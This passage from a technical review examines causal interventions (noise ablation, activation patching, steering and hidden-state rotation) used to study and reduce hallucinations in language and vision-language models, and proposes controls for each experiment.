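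Wei and colleagues also describe a threshold at which attention "locks" and errors become hard to correct. They place it where the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights with and without context reaches about 0.69, which is almost exactly the maximum possible value, ln 2. They padded the shorter list of attention weights with near-zero values before comparing, so the divergence would approach this maximum as the prompt got longer, regardless of what text was added.

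The experiment also does not establish Wei and colleagues' claim that drift causes hallucinations. They changed the text, which can affect the hidden state and the answer separately. Testing whether the hidden state affects the answer requires changing the state while keeping the text fixed.

### Disturbing the parts that carry information

Sun and colleagues tested their explanation of hallucination by intervening inside Llama2-7B-chat. In one experiment, they added noise to the attention scores of copying heads. In another, they amplified what certain later feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. They made the same changes to other heads and layers as a control, and measured how much the negative log-likelihood of truthful responses changed. Halving the probability of a token raises this quantity by ln 2, or about 0.69.

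Both changes had a significantly greater effect than the same changes to the control components. This is good evidence that these heads and layers matter for truthful responses, but it doesn't test ECS. A researcher could test ECS by varying the noise and checking whether ECS and the probability of the response fall together.

The experiment also doesn't show what the heads were doing. Copying heads may help the model repeat words from the question or from earlier in its own answer, and adding noise to them would then lower the probability of almost any fluent text. Adding the same noise to the heads when the model processes answers written without a passage would help rule this out.

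Sun and colleagues use the opposite changes to reduce hallucinations. Their method, AARF, gives more weight to copying heads and less to the feed-forward layers, and they report that it makes Llama models' responses more truthful. But AARF doesn't aim for a particular cosine similarity, so we can't infer from its success whether raising the similarity would have the same effect.

### Copying a hidden state into another run

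Activation patching can show what information a hidden state carries, whereas adding noise can show that a component is necessary. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the matching position while the model processes another prompt. In the ferry example, the researcher could replace the state at "six" in the original passage with the state at "seven" from an altered one. If the model then answers "seven", the inserted state carried the departure time. This is stronger evidence than a drop in probability because the researcher predicts a particular new answer.

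The order of processing inside the model also matters. Lepori and colleagues propose that errors occur when the model processes a question using an ambiguous word's hidden state before the context has settled the word's meaning. They call this the "race conditions hypothesis". In one of their examples, John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and the model is asked whether he can make an ATM transaction.

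A model processes all the tokens of a prompt through its layers in parallel, so it may copy information from "bank" to the question mark, the last token, before "bank" has acquired its river meaning. For example, if "bank" acquires that meaning at layer 20 but the model copies the information at layer 15, the question mark receives a representation of "bank" that is still ambiguous. Lepori and colleagues suggest interventions that could prevent such errors while the model is running.

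Timing errors are a serious problem for any similarity measure that uses only one position. The model could give the wrong answer even though the hidden state of "bank" ends up very close to "river" and "water", because the token that determines the answer read that state too early. A CAS computed at "bank" in a late layer would then be high, although the model did not use the correct information in that state.

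The hypothesis also implies that copying the later state of "bank" into an earlier layer would make the right meaning available at the question mark in time. If this corrected the answer, and copying in the state from a prompt about depositing money made it wrong again, the first copy would have restored the use of one particular cue. Moving the state closer to the prompt as a whole would be less informative, because the prompt also mentions the ATM.

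### Steering along a direction

Researchers can also add a vector to the hidden state, a method called steering. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates supported text from contextual hallucinations. They gave a model a source text followed by a continuation, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop. The model only reads the text and doesn't have to be the one that wrote the continuation.

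The probe had an F1 score of 0.99 on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. On stories that end with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut, its score was 0.75. One alternative was based on the cosine similarity between embeddings of the continuation's last sentence and the closest source sentence. When O'Neill and colleagues trained this method on one set of news summaries and tested it on the other, it did little better than chance, while the probe lost very little accuracy. Language models had written the hallucinations on request, so both methods may perform differently on natural errors.

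For the steering experiment, they trained the probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and used its weight vector w to change the state in the same layer:

h' = h + α w / ‖w‖

They made this change once, at the start of each summary, with values of α from −60 to 60. They generated 128 summaries for each value and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each one contained hallucinations.

When α was 60, hallucinations appeared in 86% of the summaries and repetition in fewer than 5%. When α was −60, hallucinations appeared in 35%, but repetition rose to 84%. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the output, which has not been shown for most detectors. But lowering α does not simply make the model use the article better, since it also makes the summaries more repetitive.

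A summary that keeps repeating a correct statement has few chances to introduce an unsupported one. The direction itself seems to partly encode repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a similar probe on a million ordinary text sequences, texts with repeated phrases, quotations or formulaic language consistently scored lowest. ECS may have the same weakness, because it should be high when an answer repeats the passage.

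A useful control would be to shift the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction, because a large disturbance can make a small model repeat itself regardless of what the direction encodes. A better measure of success would be the number of facts from the article that a summary reports correctly, since repetition can't raise that number.

O'Neill and colleagues also estimated that the signal in Gemma-2-9B came mainly from the feed-forward parts of layers 7 to 9, while the contributions of individual attention heads varied around zero. This doesn't fit easily with Sun and colleagues' emphasis on copying heads. But recognising a contradiction in a finished text is a different task from writing a supported answer, and the estimates use gradients, which only approximate the effect of changing a component.

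### Rotating hidden states towards the context

*ROT* presents the most direct intervention on similarity itself. The method builds on the finding that the hidden states of hallucinated tokens are further from both the image and the preceding text. It represents the text and the image by C_T and C_V, the averages of their hidden states weighted by attention, and computes

E = 2 − cos(h, C_T) − cos(h, C_V)

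If E exceeds a threshold in one of the middle layers, ROT rotates the state h towards a mixture of the two vectors:

target = (1 − α) C_T + α C_V

The rotation preserves the length of h and turns it through a fraction β of the angle to the target. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, β was 0.062, so a state 60° from the target would move about 3.7° in one layer. ROT can apply this rotation in any layer from 6 to 26. After layer 26, it smooths each state by replacing it with a weighted average of itself and the previous layer's state.

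The table shows hallucination rates in image descriptions on the CHAIR benchmark, in percent. The sentence rate is the share of sentences with at least one hallucinated object, and the object rate is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B: sentence | LLaVA-1.5-7B: object | Qwen2-VL-7B: sentence | Qwen2-VL-7B: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 54.4 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
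| Smoothing only | 40.5 | 12.4 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Rotation only | 38.2 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 5.2 |
| Both | 33.0 | 6.7 | 21.4 | 4.9 |

These are large improvements for LLaVA, and rotation alone accounts for most of the drop in the object rate. The model's descriptions also became slightly longer, and recall, the share of objects in the images that it mentioned, went from 75.2% to 75.6%, so the improvements didn't come from saying less. These results are the best evidence that moving a hidden state towards the context can reduce hallucinations.

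It's less clear that the rotation works by restoring the use of visual evidence. Smoothing alone reduced LLaVA's sentence rate by almost 14 points, although it doesn't move the state towards any context vector. Some of the benefit may come from making the model's processing more conservative in general.

Repetition could also explain part of the improvement. In one published example, the original description of a skateboarder includes a bench and a clock that aren't there. With ROT, the description no longer mentions them, but it places the skateboarder or his board "in the air" three times. If every mention of an object counts, repeating real objects lowers the object rate. One hallucinated object among six mentions gives a rate of 17%, and six more mentions of real objects would lower it to 8%. Repetition doesn't affect the sentence rate and recall in the same way, so it is unlikely to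 explain the whole improvement.

In the same example, the hidden state of the hallucinated word "bench" had a cosine of 0.41 with the text and 0.24 with the image, while that of "fence", a correct word in the new description, had cosines of 0.54 and 0.36. But ROT is designed to raise these cosines, so the higher values for "fence" are not independent evidence that it is better grounded.

The target is also not specific to the evidence the model needs. C_T includes the description written so far, so if the model has already described a bench that isn't in the image, rotating the hidden state towards C_T moves it closer to that error. C_V depends on the patches the model already attends to, so it gives little weight to a relevant patch that the model has barely attended to.

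ROT had a much smaller effect when the models had to decide whether a given object was in an image. On POPE, a benchmark of such yes/no questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.6%. It made about 8% fewer errors, whereas the object rate on CHAIR fell by 57%. The tasks differ in many ways, but a general improvement in the use of images should have helped with both.

A good control would be to rotate each state by the same angle towards the vector of a different image. If hallucinations fell by a similar amount, the content of the correct image would not explain the drop. The equivalent test for text would use two versions of the ferry passage, one giving the departure time as "six" and the other as "seven", and a model that ignores both. If rotating the model's hidden states towards the passage made it use the evidence again, it would answer "six" with the first version and "seven"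 with the second. If it gave the same answer both times, or declined to answer, the rotation would have raised the similarity without making the model use the departure time.
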